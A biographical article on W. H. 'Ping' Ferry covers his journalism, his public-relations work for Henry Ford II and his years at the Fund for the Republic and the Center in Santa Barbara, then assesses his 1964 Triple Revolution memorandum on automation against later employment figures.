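# W. H. Ferry: Journalist, Public-Relations Man and Vice President of the Center for the Study of Democratic Institutions

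## Who was W. H. Ferry, and how did he come to the Fund for the Republic?

Wilbur Hugh Ferry (17 December 1910 – 30 September 1995), known to nearly everyone as "Ping", was an American newspaperman and public-relations man. From 1954 to 1969 he was vice president of the Fund for the Republic, a civil-liberties organisation, and of the institute that grew out of it, the Center for the Study of Democratic Institutions in Santa Barbara, California. He is remembered today mostly for The Triple Revolution, a memorandum that a committee he had brought together sent to President Lyndon Johnson in March 1964. Its signers argued that computers and automatic machines were breaking the link between jobs and incomes, and they urged an adequate income for every person and family as a right. Ferry had become nationally known two years earlier, when he mocked J. Edgar Hoover, the director of the FBI, in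 a speech to Democrats in Seattle. In later life he and his second wife, Carol, gave money to groups that most foundations considered too radical to fund.

The full-length biography is *Ferrytale* (2002) by James A. Ward, a historian at the University of Tennessee, Chattanooga. Publishers Weekly's reviewer called it sympathetic and thought it "unabashedly celebrates his life". Ferry's papers are at Dartmouth College, where Rauner Library's *Wilbur H. Ferry papers* fill at least 74 boxes. Princeton University has a much smaller set of five folders, four on the Seattle speech and one on The Triple Revolution. Princeton's archivists also compiled a dated list of his posts, which appears in Penn Libraries' *Wilbur Hugh Ferry Papers* and supplies most of the dates below. Sources disagree on the date of his death. His friend Peter Montague gave 7 October in Rachel's Environment & Health Weekly's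 *Requiem for Ping* (1995), but The New York Times had already printed an obituary on 3 October, and the class obituary in Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *Deaths* (1996) gives 30 September.

### Detroit, Dartmouth and the newspapers

Ferry came from Detroit. His parents were Fay Ferry and Hugh Joseph Ferry, who became president and chairman of the Packard Motor Company, a maker of luxury cars. The reviewer for Publishers Weekly traced Ferry's iconoclasm to a complicated relationship with his father. Ferry was a nonconformist and a man of the left who thought the rich should use their money to improve the world.

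He went from the University of Detroit High School to Dartmouth, in New Hampshire, and graduated in 1932. He belonged to Palaeopitus and Green Key, two of the college's honorary societies. According to Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *Boat Rocker* (1966), a profile from his years of notoriety, he won his letter as centre on the 1929 football team, though he later scorned college football. He also seems to have written the alumni magazine's "Undergraduate Chair" column, judging by a joke the class secretary made in print that autumn.

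In *Class of 1932*, the same secretary, Owsley (1932), passed on a postcard from Ferry, who was spending the summer on a country estate in Germany, lying in the sun and making up puns. In the autumn he was to teach English at Choate, a boarding school in Connecticut. Ward records that John F. Kennedy was one of his pupils. Ferry stayed at Choate for about a year.

Ferry's work from 1933 to 1941 was less steady than the career in journalism that the Princeton archivists describe. Ward says he reported for several New Hampshire newspapers and, at some point, worked a craps table in Havana. One of the papers was the Manchester Union Leader. He also worked in Detroit and Puerto Rico. In the winter of 1934–35 he and another Dartmouth man, Ace Phinney, set out to drive to Mexico City with the backing of "a certain motor manufacturer", whom Owsley (1935), in *Class of 1932*, did not name. They got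 as far as San Antonio, where they sold some of their scientific equipment to pay for the journey home. They still had a movie camera, and in Fort Wayne one of them pointed it at Ferry as he came out of the Y.M.C.A., although it had no film in it.

In 1936 he was briefly director of publicity for Eastern Airlines, where he advised Eddie Rickenbacker, the First World War fighter ace who ran the company. A year later, in *Dartmouth in New York*, the alumni columnist McCarty (1937) called Ferry's career "checkered and elusive", declined to vouch for the stories about him, and noted that he used the name Ping even on his business cards. Ferry married Jolyne Marie Gillier the same year.

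His best-documented newspaper job was on the Concord Daily Monitor in New Hampshire. Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *Class Notes* (1939) reported that he was prospering there in November 1939. By the following spring he was covering city hall, and *1932* (Marks and Sheldon, 1940) printed an account of him by a veteran of the Monitor's staff. The colleague wrote that Ferry was keeping the officials "on the prod" and chaired a municipal committee on whether the city needed a new history. Ferry, who had by then paid three traffic fines himself, had also taken the chairman of the police commission, a man named Jackman, to court over a traffic violation. Jackman paid a $3 fine and sent his compliments.

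The alumni columns contain mostly friends' banter about Ferry. The Jackman story is better evidence because a colleague wrote it down at the time, long before Ferry had a reputation that could have shaped the account. At twenty-nine he was already attacking an official by name over equal treatment, and with some relish.

### The war years

Ferry left daily journalism by stages. His wartime posts overlapped, and the first of them began while he was still a newspaperman.

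| Dates | Body | Ferry's post | What the body did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940–44 | International Labour Organization | Consultant | Drew up international standards for working conditions |
| 1942–44 | Office of Price Administration, New Hampshire | Chief investigator | Enforced price ceilings and rationing |
| 1944 | Congress of Industrial Organizations (CIO) | Director of public relations | Joined the industrial unions in one federation |
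| 1945 | U.S. Strategic Bombing Survey, Southwest Pacific | Member | Studied the effects of Allied bombing |

The sources differ slightly on Ferry's titles. Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's 1966 profile calls him chief press officer of the International Labour Organization, a more senior title than consultant, though he may have held both in turn. The profile is more specific than the Princeton list about his CIO job, describing it as publicity work for the federation's political action committee, the CIO-PAC. Sidney Hillman, the leader of the clothing workers' union, headed the committee, which worked in 1944 to turn out the labour vote for Franklin Roosevelt. The CIO, which included the United Automobile Workers, had organised Detroit's car plants. Ferry, the son of a Packard executive, wrote for the federation during the election year and was working for Ford a year later.

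### Earl Newsom and Company

In 1945 Ferry joined Earl Newsom and Company of New York, where he was a partner until 1954. Newsom called himself a counsel on public relations. He advised the heads of companies on how to behave towards the public, starting from opinion surveys that he often got from the pollster Elmo Roper. Unlike a press agent, he issued no press releases for his clients and did not deal with reporters on their behalf. His staff wrote and edited what a client needed and helped it build its own public-relations department. Everyone in the firm worked on every account.

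For example, when a vice president of Standard Oil of New Jersey was offered an award for his work on education, the company asked Newsom whether he should accept it. Newsom advised against it because, according to Drilled's *Earl Newsom*, he feared that people would see the company's gifts to universities as a publicity stunt.

Roper had been pressing the Ford Motor Company to hire Newsom for some time. Newsom expected the Fords to be hard to manage and at first said he was too busy, giving way only after a meeting in 1945. His client was Henry Ford II, who took over the company that September at the age of 28. Drilled mistakenly identifies the client as his grandfather, the elder Henry Ford. Newsom planned to make Ford an "industrial statesman" who gave speeches, met politicians and spoke for American industry as a whole. Ford had no public record and needed someone to write those speeches,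 and that was Ferry's job. Ford was Ferry's main client throughout his time at the firm. According to Ward, Ferry also worked closely with John D. Rockefeller. This must be the son or the grandson of that name, since the founder of Standard Oil had died in 1937.

The firm's politics were far from Hillman's. In a strategy paper written early in 1945, Newsom ranked keeping Americans convinced of the worth of free enterprise next after beating the Axis and holding down inflation. He worried that they had grown used to government looking after them. When Ford withdrew the paid lunch period after the war, Newsom devised a campaign inside the company that presented management as fair, the paid lunch as Communist and the strikers as criminals. Nothing ties Ferry to that campaign by name, but he almost certainly knew about it, since he was a partner in a small firm where everyone shared the accounts,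 and Ford was the account he knew best.

His admirers often cited these years as proof that he was no mere dreamer, and the 1966 profile presented them as practical experience that his critics could not deny. The years were of more immediate use in giving him influence with Henry Ford II just as the Ford family's foundation was becoming the richest in the country.

### The Ford Foundation and the Fund for the Republic

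Ward credits Ferry with helping Ford establish the Ford Foundation. The foundation dates from 1936, when Ferry was at Eastern Airlines, so Ward can only mean its expansion after the war from a local charity into a national one. The foundation used the Newsom firm, and in 1951 Ferry became the foundation's public-relations adviser while remaining a partner in the firm.

The foundation's president was Paul G. Hoffman, who had run the Studebaker car company and then the Marshall Plan, the American programme of aid to post-war Europe. Ferry advised Hoffman and the trustees on much more than publicity, including civil liberties, as Penn Libraries note, and a possible peace agency funded by the foundation. This was consistent with Newsom's idea of a counsel as someone who told clients what to do as well as how to present it.

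Robert M. Hutchins, one of Hoffman's associate directors, became a friend of Ferry's. Hutchins had become president of the University of Chicago at thirty and had led it for two decades. He believed that most Americans lacked the liberal education a democracy depends on, and that this left them open to demagogues such as Senator Joseph McCarthy, whose hunt for Communists in government began in 1950. He also believed that Communists were entitled to the same constitutional protection as anyone else. Many people took this as approval of Communism, and his brusque manner made matters worse.

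The Fund for the Republic came out of this circle. Its purpose, in the foundation's words, was to support work against "restrictions on freedom of thought, inquiry and expression" and to develop ways of protecting those rights. The foundation's trustees also knew it would take up racial and religious discrimination. They concluded that the work needed a separate organisation, and they agreed not to manage the Fund's affairs or review it each year.

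The money came in two parts, which is why sources differ on when the Fund began. Penn Libraries' *Fund for the Republic Records* give the sequence. On 4 October 1951 the trustees authorised the Fund and allotted it $1 million, enough to find directors, hire lawyers and apply for tax exemption. It became a corporation in New York on 9 December 1952, and its board first met the next day. In February 1953 the board proposed a programme with two immediate projects, a statement of what American liberty consisted of and a study of the Communist threat inside the country. On 23 February the trustees voted the Fund another $14 million on a motion by Henry Ford II.

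It is unclear how much Ferry contributed to the Fund's creation. Penn Libraries say that he and Hutchins conceived the idea, and Ward says that the two men set it up together. But in the archivists' detailed history, written from the Fund's own records, Hoffman and Hutchins look for the directors, and Ferry does not appear until 1954. The same history traces the concern behind the Fund to 1950, a year before Ferry became the foundation's adviser. Minutes rarely record an adviser's part, however, and civil liberties were among the subjects on which Ferry was advising Hoffman in the year the trustees approved the proposal for the Fund. He most likely helped turn the foundation's existing concern into that proposal.

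In its first year the Fund turned down forty-six applications and made four grants, worth $174,500 in all. Hoffman, who had resigned from the foundation in January 1953, was now the Fund's chairman. Its first full president, the Republican congressman Clifford Case, started in September 1953 and left after six months to run for the Senate. By then a House committee under Representative B. Carroll Reece was investigating the large foundations, and the Fund was among its chief targets. The four directors who led the search for a successor, one of them Elmo Roper, approached Hutchins, though a cautious board would have looked for someone quieter. He took office on 1 June 1954.

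Hutchins brought Ferry in at once. Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *Freedom's His Job* (1954) announced in October that the Fund had elected him vice president and that he had given up his partnership with Newsom to accept. Some later notices, including the class obituary, place him at the Center from 1954, but it was not founded until 1959. Ferry's first post was in New York, where Hutchins left him to run the Fund's headquarters while keeping his own office in Pasadena, California.

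## What did Ferry do at the Fund and the Center, and why did he leave?

### The Fund under attack

Ferry ran the Fund's New York headquarters and also handled its public relations, which was probably the harder job. The Fund gave money to churches, schools and social agencies that had got into trouble for trying to apply the Bill of Rights. It also paid for a study of blacklisting by the journalist John Cogley. Harry Ashmore, an Arkansas newspaper editor who joined the board in 1954 and later helped to run the Center, left the fullest insider's account. In *The End of the Hutchins Era*, Ashmore (1984) recalled that the grants made Hutchins and his associates prime targets for the right-wing press. The congressional investigations continued, and opponents tried to shut the Fund down by removing its tax exemption.

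The American Legion, a large veterans' organisation, also opposed the Fund. The November cover of Facts Forum (1955) set Hutchins against Seaborn Collins, the Legion's national commander for 1954–55, under the question of who was right about the Fund. The same issue included a warning that a liberal preacher was far more dangerous than Karl Marx in the library. The Fund's directors were unlikely to be subversives. The broadcaster Eric Sevareid described them as some of the most respectable and successful business and professional men in the country.

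On the disputed question of who thought of the Fund, Ashmore calls Ferry "instrumental in its creation by Ford". Ashmore had no motive to flatter him, since by then Ferry had sued the institution that Ashmore helped to run.

### The Center in Santa Barbara

Hutchins had long wanted a permanent community of thinkers, free of academic departments. In 1957 the board let him try the idea with twelve part-time consultants, who studied the corporation, the trade union, the mass media and other institutions. Adolf Berle, a Columbia law professor, led the work on the corporation. The programme produced more than fifty publications and distributed over a million copies, according to the University of California, Santa Barbara's *Guide to the Center for the Study of Democratic Institutions Collection* (1999).

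In June 1959 the board agreed to stop making grants and to spend what remained on the Center. The Ford money would last about three years. By September Ferry and the rest of the staff had moved into a Spanish-style mansion, which Hutchins called "El Parthenon", on 41 acres outside Santa Barbara.

Sources differ on Ferry's position at the Center. Penn Libraries call him its staff director, whose duties included research, conferences and a magazine. In 1966 Dartmouth Alumni Magazine described him as staff director only of the Center's study of the economic order. The narrower title is more likely, because Frank Kelly, another vice president, was staff administrator until 1967. Ferry's admirers remembered him as second in command. If he was, he lost that position by 1967, when Ashmore became executive vice president.

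The Center's main activity was discussion. At eleven in the morning a discussion leader had twenty minutes to present a topic, usually from a paper the others had already received. Twelve to sixteen regular participants and their guests then argued about it through lunch, and could resume the next day. Hutchins presided but seldom interrupted. The university's archivists describe the sessions as almost daily, while Time's *Demise of the Center* put the average at three mornings a week. The staff recorded every session and edited some into tapes for radio stations, classrooms and discussion groups.

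At first the Center gave its pamphlets away. Later it sold memberships at ten dollars or more a year, and The Center Magazine had a hundred thousand subscribers within two years. The Center also held large public meetings, partly to attract rich donors. At the first meeting, in January 1962, 1,500 people filled a New York hotel ballroom, and Robert Kennedy, the attorney general, was one of the speakers.

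Hutchins said that the Center's purpose was to clarify questions, not to tell people what to think. Some of his own directors worried that it would become a place where elitist intellectuals spoke only to each other. Critics on the left called it an ivory tower, and critics on the right suspected it of fomenting revolution. The morning discussions gave little basis for the right's suspicion, but a 1967 conference of student leaders gave it some support. One of the students called for terrorism on a scale that would "demoralize and castrate America". According to Ashmore, most of the Fellows, as the regular participants were by then called, rejected this, but their replies never got as much attention as the news reports. The Chicago Tribune wanted the Justice Department to pursue "the Santa Barbara clique" and its wealthy patrons.

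Ferry wrote and spoke to provoke. The journalist Victor Navasky profiled him in The Atlantic in July 1966 under the title "Ping Ferry, the Happy Heretic". He called Ferry a satirist, preacher, popularizer and devil's advocate, among other things, and suspected that the country would be worse off if Ferry "contracted laryngitis". The alumni magazine thought Ferry infuriated many readers because he attacked an institution and then offered no remedy. "I leave that up to the technicians," he said. This was close to Hutchins's own rule, but it left any argument for changing how an institution worked incomplete.

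### Corporations as governments

The gap is visible in the best of his early essays, "The Corporation for Good As Well As Gain" (1960), which Rachel's Environment & Health Weekly quoted at length after his death. Ferry began from the claim that "all corporations are governments". He argued that each has a theory of how to rule, whether or not it admits to one, and that most are despotisms of varying benevolence. He saw something of the medieval barony in nearly all of them, and he knew at least one such company well from his years with Henry Ford II. He also recalled a great company that boasted of having copied the German Army's staff system.

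Ferry also argued that employees are capable of governing a company, since as citizens they choose the government of a powerful nation. They have an interest in governing it too, since they spend most of their waking hours there. People, he said, are entitled to a voice in whatever touches them "daily and intimately". He therefore wanted companies to have constitutions, legislatures and judicial decisions in place of arbitrary orders.

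He fairly stated the economists' objection. They argued that efficiency requires decisions from the top, by people with complete information about markets, processes and costs, and that a company that put such decisions to a vote would make them badly.

Ferry replied that nobody knew whether the objection was true, because nobody had tried to find out. He also thought it absurd to trust people with the affairs of a nation but not with those of something smaller. Where employees had set their own working conditions, he added, production had held up and people had enjoyed themselves. He thought enjoyment was among the most important parts of the case, because few people outside the privileged found any joy or freedom in their work.

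The first reply was too sweeping even in 1960. Since 1951, West German law had given workers' representatives as many seats as shareholders' representatives on the supervisory boards of coal and steel companies. That precedent would have helped him, since those companies had kept producing. His third reply proves less than he needed, because a workforce that can sensibly arrange its own shifts may still be a poor judge of whether to build a new plant.

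The comparison with the nation is stronger than it looks if employees vote for managers. Citizens choose and dismiss the people who set the defence budget but do not vote on the budget itself. A company could likewise keep decisions central while letting its employees choose who makes them, and the efficiency objection has little force against that arrangement. A harder problem, which Ferry's answer does not address, is that employees and the public can want different things. He also wanted the most influential industries to accept some of the accountability of public institutions, because their decisions affect everyone. But the workers in a polluting mill might vote to keep it as it is, and the town downstream would have no say. Ferry made a good case that employees deserve a vote, but he left open who else should have one and what they should vote on.

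### The Seattle speech

On 7 August 1962 Ferry spoke to the Western States Democratic Conference in Seattle on "Myths, Cliches and Stereotypes". He attacked J. Edgar Hoover, whom public figures rarely criticised, and disputed Hoover's account of the Communist menace in the United States. Peter Montague, who admired Ferry, later recalled that Ferry called Hoover a phoney and a demagogue. The catalogue entry for Pacifica Radio Archives' *Myths and the press* (1962) dates the speech to 2 August, but 7 August is more likely because the Center issued its press release on 8 August. A list of the Center's releases in the Online Archive of California gives that release's heading as the Fund's dispute with Hoover, so the Center was not treating the speech as Ferry's private opinion.

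Ferry also collected material on Jack Levine, a former FBI agent who claimed that the bureau had many informants inside the Communist Party, which would mean that some of the Communists Hoover warned about were working for the FBI.

Politicians of both parties criticized the speech. Robert Kennedy, whose elder brother had been Ferry's pupil at Choate, denounced it, and Bourke Hickenlooper, a Republican from Iowa, attacked it on the floor of the Senate. Newspapers across the country attacked it too. On 17 August The Spokesman-Review of Spokane ran an article by Walter Trohan under the headline "Who Is Wilbur Ferry?" Members of the public wrote to Ferry, some in support. On 10 September KPFA, a listener-supported station in Berkeley, broadcast a documentary of nearly an hour about the press's reaction. Hoover himself referred to the speech when he addressed the American Legion on 9 October.

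Kennedy agreed with much of Ferry's argument. Five months earlier, Kennedy (1962), in *Excerpts from Remarks*, had told a business audience that the American Communist Party had no strength as a political party and that Communists abroad were a far greater threat. In an NBC interview on 2 September, reprinted in the Congressional Record (1962), he called it a disservice to see a Communist "under every bush or behind every tree". He said he had asked the John Birch Society, a far-right group, to name the Communists it claimed were in the government, and had never received an answer. He differed from Ferry over the FBI. He thought the party had to be watched because Moscow controlled it, and that the FBI was doing that job superbly.

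Kennedy and Ferry did not differ much about the danger itself, and Kennedy had a fair point about watching the party. Some American Communists had spied for the Soviet Union in the 1930s and 1940s, and a party that fails at elections can still help a foreign intelligence service. Later evidence strongly supports Ferry's distrust of Hoover. In 1975 a Senate committee under Frank Church investigated the intelligence agencies. Nicholas Katzenbach, a former attorney general, told it that the FBI's efforts to intimidate, harass and discredit Martin Luther King were unlawful. He was most shocked that Hoover had apparently known and approved. Ferry could not have known about these abuses in 1962, and some had not yet happened.

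### Race, Vietnam and the police

Ferry's views on race hardened over the decade. In 1960 he still thought that companies could narrow the gulf between black and white Americans through their own hiring policies, without a government decree. By April 1965 he was describing them as two nations. Ferry (1965) made this case in *The White Nation and the Black*, written for the readers of Liberation, a pacifist magazine, while Congress was still debating the Voting Rights Act and more than a year before "Black Power" became a national slogan.

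"Farewell to Integration" followed in 1967. A later reviewer wrote that Ferry proposed autonomous "black colonies", though the phrase is probably the reviewer's summary, not Ferry's own wording. The National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) and King both supported integration and rejected this kind of separatism. Self-government would also have done little for districts that lacked money for schools and housing, since white people held most of that money.

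On Vietnam, Ferry went further than the Center did. The Center brought people from many countries to Geneva in May 1967 to discuss peace, and Ashmore says that the Johnson administration tried to sabotage the meeting. Ashmore and William Baggs, another of the Center's principals, also went to Hanoi twice, hoping to help bring about a negotiated settlement. Ferry, who had published an essay called "What Price Peace" in 1963, was advocating open disobedience by January 1968, while his colleagues were still trying to bring the American and North Vietnamese governments together. That month he signed the Writers and Editors War Tax Protest, whose signers vowed to refuse tax payments in protest against the war.

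He also wanted to abolish the CIA, which he considered worse than useless. In 1969 he published "The Police State Is Here". Taken literally, the title was wrong, since he was free to publish the essay and, in the same period, to take a powerful institution to court. But it was less fanciful than most readers could have known, because COINTELPRO, the FBI's programme of covert operations against domestic groups, was still running. The Church Committee heard that even after the programme's supposed end in 1971, the bureau leaked damaging information about a lawyer for Daniel Ellsberg, who had given the Pentagon Papers to the press. Hoover had approved sending copies of the resulting article to senior officials, with nothing to show that the FBI was behind it.

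### The dismissal of 1969

In short accounts, Ferry lost his job after an internal feud. Ashmore's longer version begins with Hutchins's search for a successor. From age sixty-five, Hutchins pressed the board to find one, but the directors waited for him to name his choice, and he refused. He then tried to make the Fellows a self-governing body that could outlast him, and brought in the sociologist John Seeley as dean. After months of discussion, Hutchins told Seeley in a note that this group could not govern itself. He wrote that many had become members by accident and that some were merely airing their own prejudices.

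On 7 May Hutchins told the Fellows that he would "refound" the Center. Ashmore gives the year as 1968, but it was almost certainly 1969, since the university's guide dates the first Senior Fellows from that year. Hutchins would appoint himself a Senior Fellow and choose one other, and the two would then add more by unanimous vote. Nobody objected aloud. Two days later the board approved the plan and agreed to generous severance pay for those who would have to leave.

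Hutchins's first choice was Harvey Wheeler, a political scientist who thought none of the existing Fellows worthy and refused to agree to any appointment until Hutchins had tried to recruit leading scholars from elsewhere. Hutchins tried by telephone and cable, but none was available at such short notice, and Wheeler gave way. The new Senior Fellows were Ashmore, Cogley, the writer Elisabeth Mann Borgese, the philosopher John Wilkinson and Rexford Tugwell, a former adviser to Franklin Roosevelt.

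Ferry was not among them. Five others, including Seeley and the Episcopal bishop James Pike, reluctantly took their severance pay. Ferry turned down an offer of two years' salary and went to court, arguing that the Center had no right to fire him. The case led to long depositions, bad publicity and large legal bills. One of the lawyers said the quarrel was really a divorce and had little to do with money. In the end the two sides settled on the terms of the original offer, so no court decided whether Ferry was right.

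Ashmore does not explain why Hutchins dropped a friend who had worked beside him for fifteen years. Ferry's not being a scholar cannot have been the only reason, since Ashmore and Cogley were journalists. Frank Kelly, who had also been a Fellow, was not selected either but remained a vice president until 1974, so somebody must have decided against keeping Ferry even as an administrator.

Ferry's politics may have counted against him. Ashmore had led a study of school desegregation for the Ford Foundation, and Ferry had written a farewell to integration. Ashmore also says that few people at the Center were drawn to the black militants, and that Hutchins disliked the irrational side of the youth movement, with which Seeley sympathised. This evidence is circumstantial, and it comes from Ashmore, who kept his place and soon became the Center's president. The unanimity rule makes it harder still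 to say who was responsible, because Wheeler could have kept Ferry out even if Hutchins had wanted him. The Center's legal files on the case are now at the university in Santa Barbara.

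## What did Ferry say about automation and technology, and was he right?

### "Caught on the Horn of Plenty"

In January 1962, seven months before the Seattle speech, the Center published Ferry's pamphlet "Caught on the Horn of Plenty". He claimed that the United States was fast becoming a country without enough "jobs of the conventional kind" for everyone. Machines would produce more and more goods, while a growing number of people would have no part in making them. Ferry called these people the "liberated margin". The name suggests that he thought losing a job brought some freedom as well as the loss of a wage.

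The Center was already studying the subject. In *Cybernation*, a report to the Center, Michael (1962) called computer-controlled production "cybernation", and Ferry and his allies adopted the word. Donald Michael expected machines to take over routine work in offices and services as well as in factories, so that services would no longer absorb the workers factories laid off. He favoured a large programme of public works.

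Mattick (1962), a Marxist and an early critic of Ferry, quoted Ferry's sentence about jobs in *The Economics of Cybernation* and agreed that unemployment would probably grow. But he doubted that automation had caused the unemployment of the time, pointing out that sixteen million Americans had been out of work in the Depression. He thought weak investment might be the cause. He also argued that firms would install the new machines only where they raised profits, and that replacing all the country's equipment would take generations. This argument was a good reason to doubt Ferry's word "rapidly", even for someone who accepted the rest of his claim.

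### The committee and its memorandum

By March 1964 Ferry had brought together the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964). On 22 March the committee sent its memorandum, The Triple Revolution, to President Johnson, the party leaders in both houses of Congress and Secretary of Labor Willard Wirtz. The committee printed the memorandum itself, but it used the Center's post-office box, and people often describe the text as a Center publication.

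Most of the ideas came from Robert Theobald, a consulting economist whose *Free Men and Free Markets* had recently appeared. *Cybernation and Human Rights* (Theobald, 1964), an article he wrote that summer for Liberation, used many of the same figures as the committee, often in nearly the same words. He distinguished cybernation from the older automation, in which a line of machines could make an engine block without human help but could do little else. A computer could direct machines flexibly, and he thought it would in time take over all repetitive work, mental as well as physical. He wrote that some authorities expected conventional production to need as little as 10% or even 2% of the labour force.

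The covering letter listed twenty-six names and the printed edition thirty-four. They included the chemist Linus Pauling; the Swedish economist Gunnar Myrdal; Gerard Piel, the publisher of *Scientific American*; Michael Harrington, the author of *The Other America*; Ralph Helstein, who led the packinghouse workers' union; Tom Hayden and Todd Gitlin of Students for a Democratic Society; and Hugh Hester, a retired brigadier general. Myrdal added that he agreed broadly, "though not entirely so".

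Two signers, Theobald and James Boggs, rejected the memorandum's programme for the transition. Boggs was a Detroit car worker who had written that the country was on the threshold of a workless society. In a footnote, the two men argued that machines would fill any new openings for conventional work and that people would turn to new kinds of "work" and "leisure". They thought the programme suited an economy of scarcity better than the transition to abundance.

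Their objection was sound on the committee's own premises. The programme included at least $2 billion a year of public works, with an estimated 150,000 to 200,000 jobs for each billion. Spending $2 billion would have employed 300,000 to 400,000 people, at most a twentieth of the eight million who the committee believed wanted work and had none. If cybernation was ending the need for labour, public works on this scale would have made little difference.

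### The argument and its figures

The memorandum named three revolutions, in cybernation, weapons and human rights, but most of it concerned the first. The argument ran as follows:

1. Computers joined to self-regulating machines can produce almost without limit, and they need less and less human labour.
2. Most people get the right to consume by holding a job.
3. People who lose their jobs fall back on small welfare payments and cannot buy what the machines could make, which costs other workers their jobs too.
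4. Society should therefore give every individual and family an adequate income as a right.

The third step mattered most, because economists had long answered fears about machinery by arguing that higher output creates new demand. The committee accepted that demand could grow but thought it would not grow fast enough. Total hours worked rise only when output grows faster than output per hour. If output per hour rises by 3.5% a year and the labour force by about 1.5%, the economy has to grow by about 5% a year just to stop unemployment from rising. In 1963, 5% growth came to roughly $30 billion, the figure the committee gave. It wanted a further $40 to $60 billion to bring unemployment down to an acceptable level.

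As evidence, the committee noted that output per hour had grown by more than 3.5% a year in 1961–63, while official unemployment had stayed at or above 5.5% throughout the decade. It thought that twice as many people wanted work as the official four million, because many had stopped looking. It credited private industry's own efforts with only about 200,000 of the 4.3 million jobs created between 1957 and 1962. More than half of the new jobs were in the public sector, mainly in teaching, so the committee must have attributed most of the remaining private jobs to government spending. Military and space programmes directly employed another six to eight million people, and the committee doubted that this support would last.

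These figures were weaker evidence than they looked. Harrington's *Statues of Daedalus* (1965) put productivity growth at 2.4% a year from 1909 to 1962 and 3.6% from 1960 to 1963. At the higher rate, output per hour doubles in about twenty years instead of twenty-nine, which is a real change but hardly a new era of production. The higher rate also covers the recovery from the recession of 1960–61, when productivity usually jumps because firms raise output before they hire. The jobs figure has a similar flaw because it starts near the top of a boom, in 1957, and runs through two recessions.

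Besides the income and the public works, the committee proposed:

- federal programmes to train another 100,000 teachers a year;
- 700,000 to a million low-cost homes a year;
- new public transport and a public power system;
- heavier taxes on excess profits;
- trade unions for the unemployed;
- government licensing to regulate "the speed and direction of cybernation" and so reduce hardship.

The licensing proposal fits poorly with the rest, because the signers had rejected calls to slow technical change and wanted planning agencies to encourage cybernation. They seem to have meant licensing to steer the transition, perhaps by delaying a particular installation until the workers had somewhere to go. They did not explain who would need a licence, or on what grounds an official could refuse one.

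### The White House, the press and Modern Age

Lee C. White, an assistant special counsel to Johnson, replied for the White House on 6 April in a letter addressed to Ferry. He listed what the president was already doing, including the war on poverty, a committee on the economic effects of disarmament and a request to Congress for a commission on technological change. He promised to give the signers' analysis "thoughtful consideration". White was polite but did not address the main disagreement, since the signers had told Johnson that such measures seemed bound to fall short.

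Newspapers were much less polite. A profile of Ferry in Dartmouth Alumni Magazine described front-page coverage and a barrage of denunciation. The New York Herald Tribune titled its editorial "Just Roll Around Heaven All Day", and the Chicago Tribune chose "The More Abundant Hell". Ferry complained that many readers thought the committee wanted a society of beer drinking, television and "general lollygagging". The signers had hoped that people would teach, learn and take up other useful activities that made no profit, but they offered little evidence that people would do so.

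The memorandum also had admirers. Martin Luther King used its three revolutions in a sermon at Washington's National Cathedral on 31 March 1968, four days before his assassination. The novelist Philip José Farmer set his story "Riders of the Purple Wage" (1967) in a society where most people live on a guaranteed income.

Robert L. Cunningham, a philosopher at the University of San Francisco, published the most careful critique in the conservative journal Modern Age, probably in 1965. Ferry had helped by giving him access to his own files of clippings and unpublished papers. Cunningham first attacked the idea of abundance. Ferry had written in a September 1964 staff paper that cybernation was opening an era of plenty, and that economics, as the science of scarcity, would have to change. Cunningham replied that a family whose income rose from $7,000 to $50,000 would still want more than it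 could buy, and would still have to choose. He was right about economics, but the committee's proposal required only enough output to give everyone an adequate income, not an end to scarcity.

Cunningham's second objection was about cost. He quoted an estimate by the Chicago economist Yale Brozen that automating American manufacturing as fully as possible would take $2.5 trillion, or about two centuries of investment at the current rate. Like Mattick, whose politics were entirely different, Cunningham saw that a machine can be technically superior and still not worth buying. Ferry's argument was weak on this point. He wrote that airlines were buying large jets "not because they are profitable" but because technology had made them available. Airlines did struggle to fill their first jets, but by the middle of the decade they were making record profits with them.

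Cunningham then imagined that factories and offices had received fifty million robots free of charge. He argued that goods would become cheaper and displaced workers would face a painful search for new jobs, but there would be no permanent unemployment. West Germany was automating faster than the United States and still had six vacancies for every unemployed worker.

Even so, he saw some merit in a guaranteed income as a simpler way to help poor people who could not work. He pointed to Milton Friedman's negative income tax, under which the government pays people whose incomes fall below a set level. Ferry himself had said that the committee could have cited Friedman.

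### How the forecast turned out

The committee wrote that the changes it predicted would come "in the very near future", and that private industry would create no significant number of jobs in the coming years. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' annual averages for people aged sixteen and over show that this did not happen.

| Year | Unemployment rate | Share of adults in the labour force |
|---|---|---|
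| 1964 | 5.2% | 58.7% |
| 1965 | 4.5% | 58.9% |
| 1966 | 3.8% | 59.2% |
| 1967 | 3.8% | 59.6% |
| 1968 | 3.6% | 59.6% |
| 1969 | 3.5% | 60.1% |

Private employers outside farming added about nine million jobs between 1964 and 1969. Unemployment was already falling when Theobald wrote his Liberation article, and he gave the latest figure as 5.1%. He attributed the fall mainly to people no longer looking for work. That was a reasonable suspicion in 1964, but if he had been right, the share of adults in the labour force would have kept shrinking. Instead it grew, because women were taking jobs faster than men were leaving them.

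The large tax cut that Johnson signed less than a month before the memorandum explains the early fall in unemployment better than the Vietnam War does. Unemployment was down to 4% by December 1965, when most of the war spending was still to come. The war did help later in the decade by putting men into uniform and money into arms factories, and a defender of the memorandum could point out that its signers had warned that military spending was holding up employment. Ben Seligman, one of the signers, described the rival view in Commentary's *Automation and the State*. He wrote that the president's Council of Economic Advisers believed more investment and consumer demand would do more than anything else for displaced workers. Events over the next two years supported the Council's view.

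The committee was more accurate about race. It had expected no substantial drop in black unemployment, but the rate for nonwhite workers, the category used in official statistics, fell from 9.6% to 6.4%. That was still about twice the white rate, and about one in four nonwhite teenagers who wanted work had none in 1969. The disadvantage the signers described persisted even when jobs were plentiful, which suggests that machines were not its main cause.

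The commission that White had mentioned in his letter reported in February 1966. Its members included the economist Robert Solow, the sociologist Daniel Bell and Walter Reuther, the president of the car workers' union. They found that productivity had grown by about 3.2% a year since the war, compared with 2% before it. They thought this increase was too small to explain the high unemployment of the early 1960s, which they blamed on slow growth in demand. They concluded that technology "eliminates jobs, not work". They still proposed public jobs for people who could find no others, and asked Congress to study a minimum income.

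Bell later wrote that the cybernetic revolution had "quickly proved to be illusory". According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Technology's Revenge*, the advanced economies kept creating well-paid jobs for workers of average skill until the early 1970s, even though automation was supposed to destroy those jobs.

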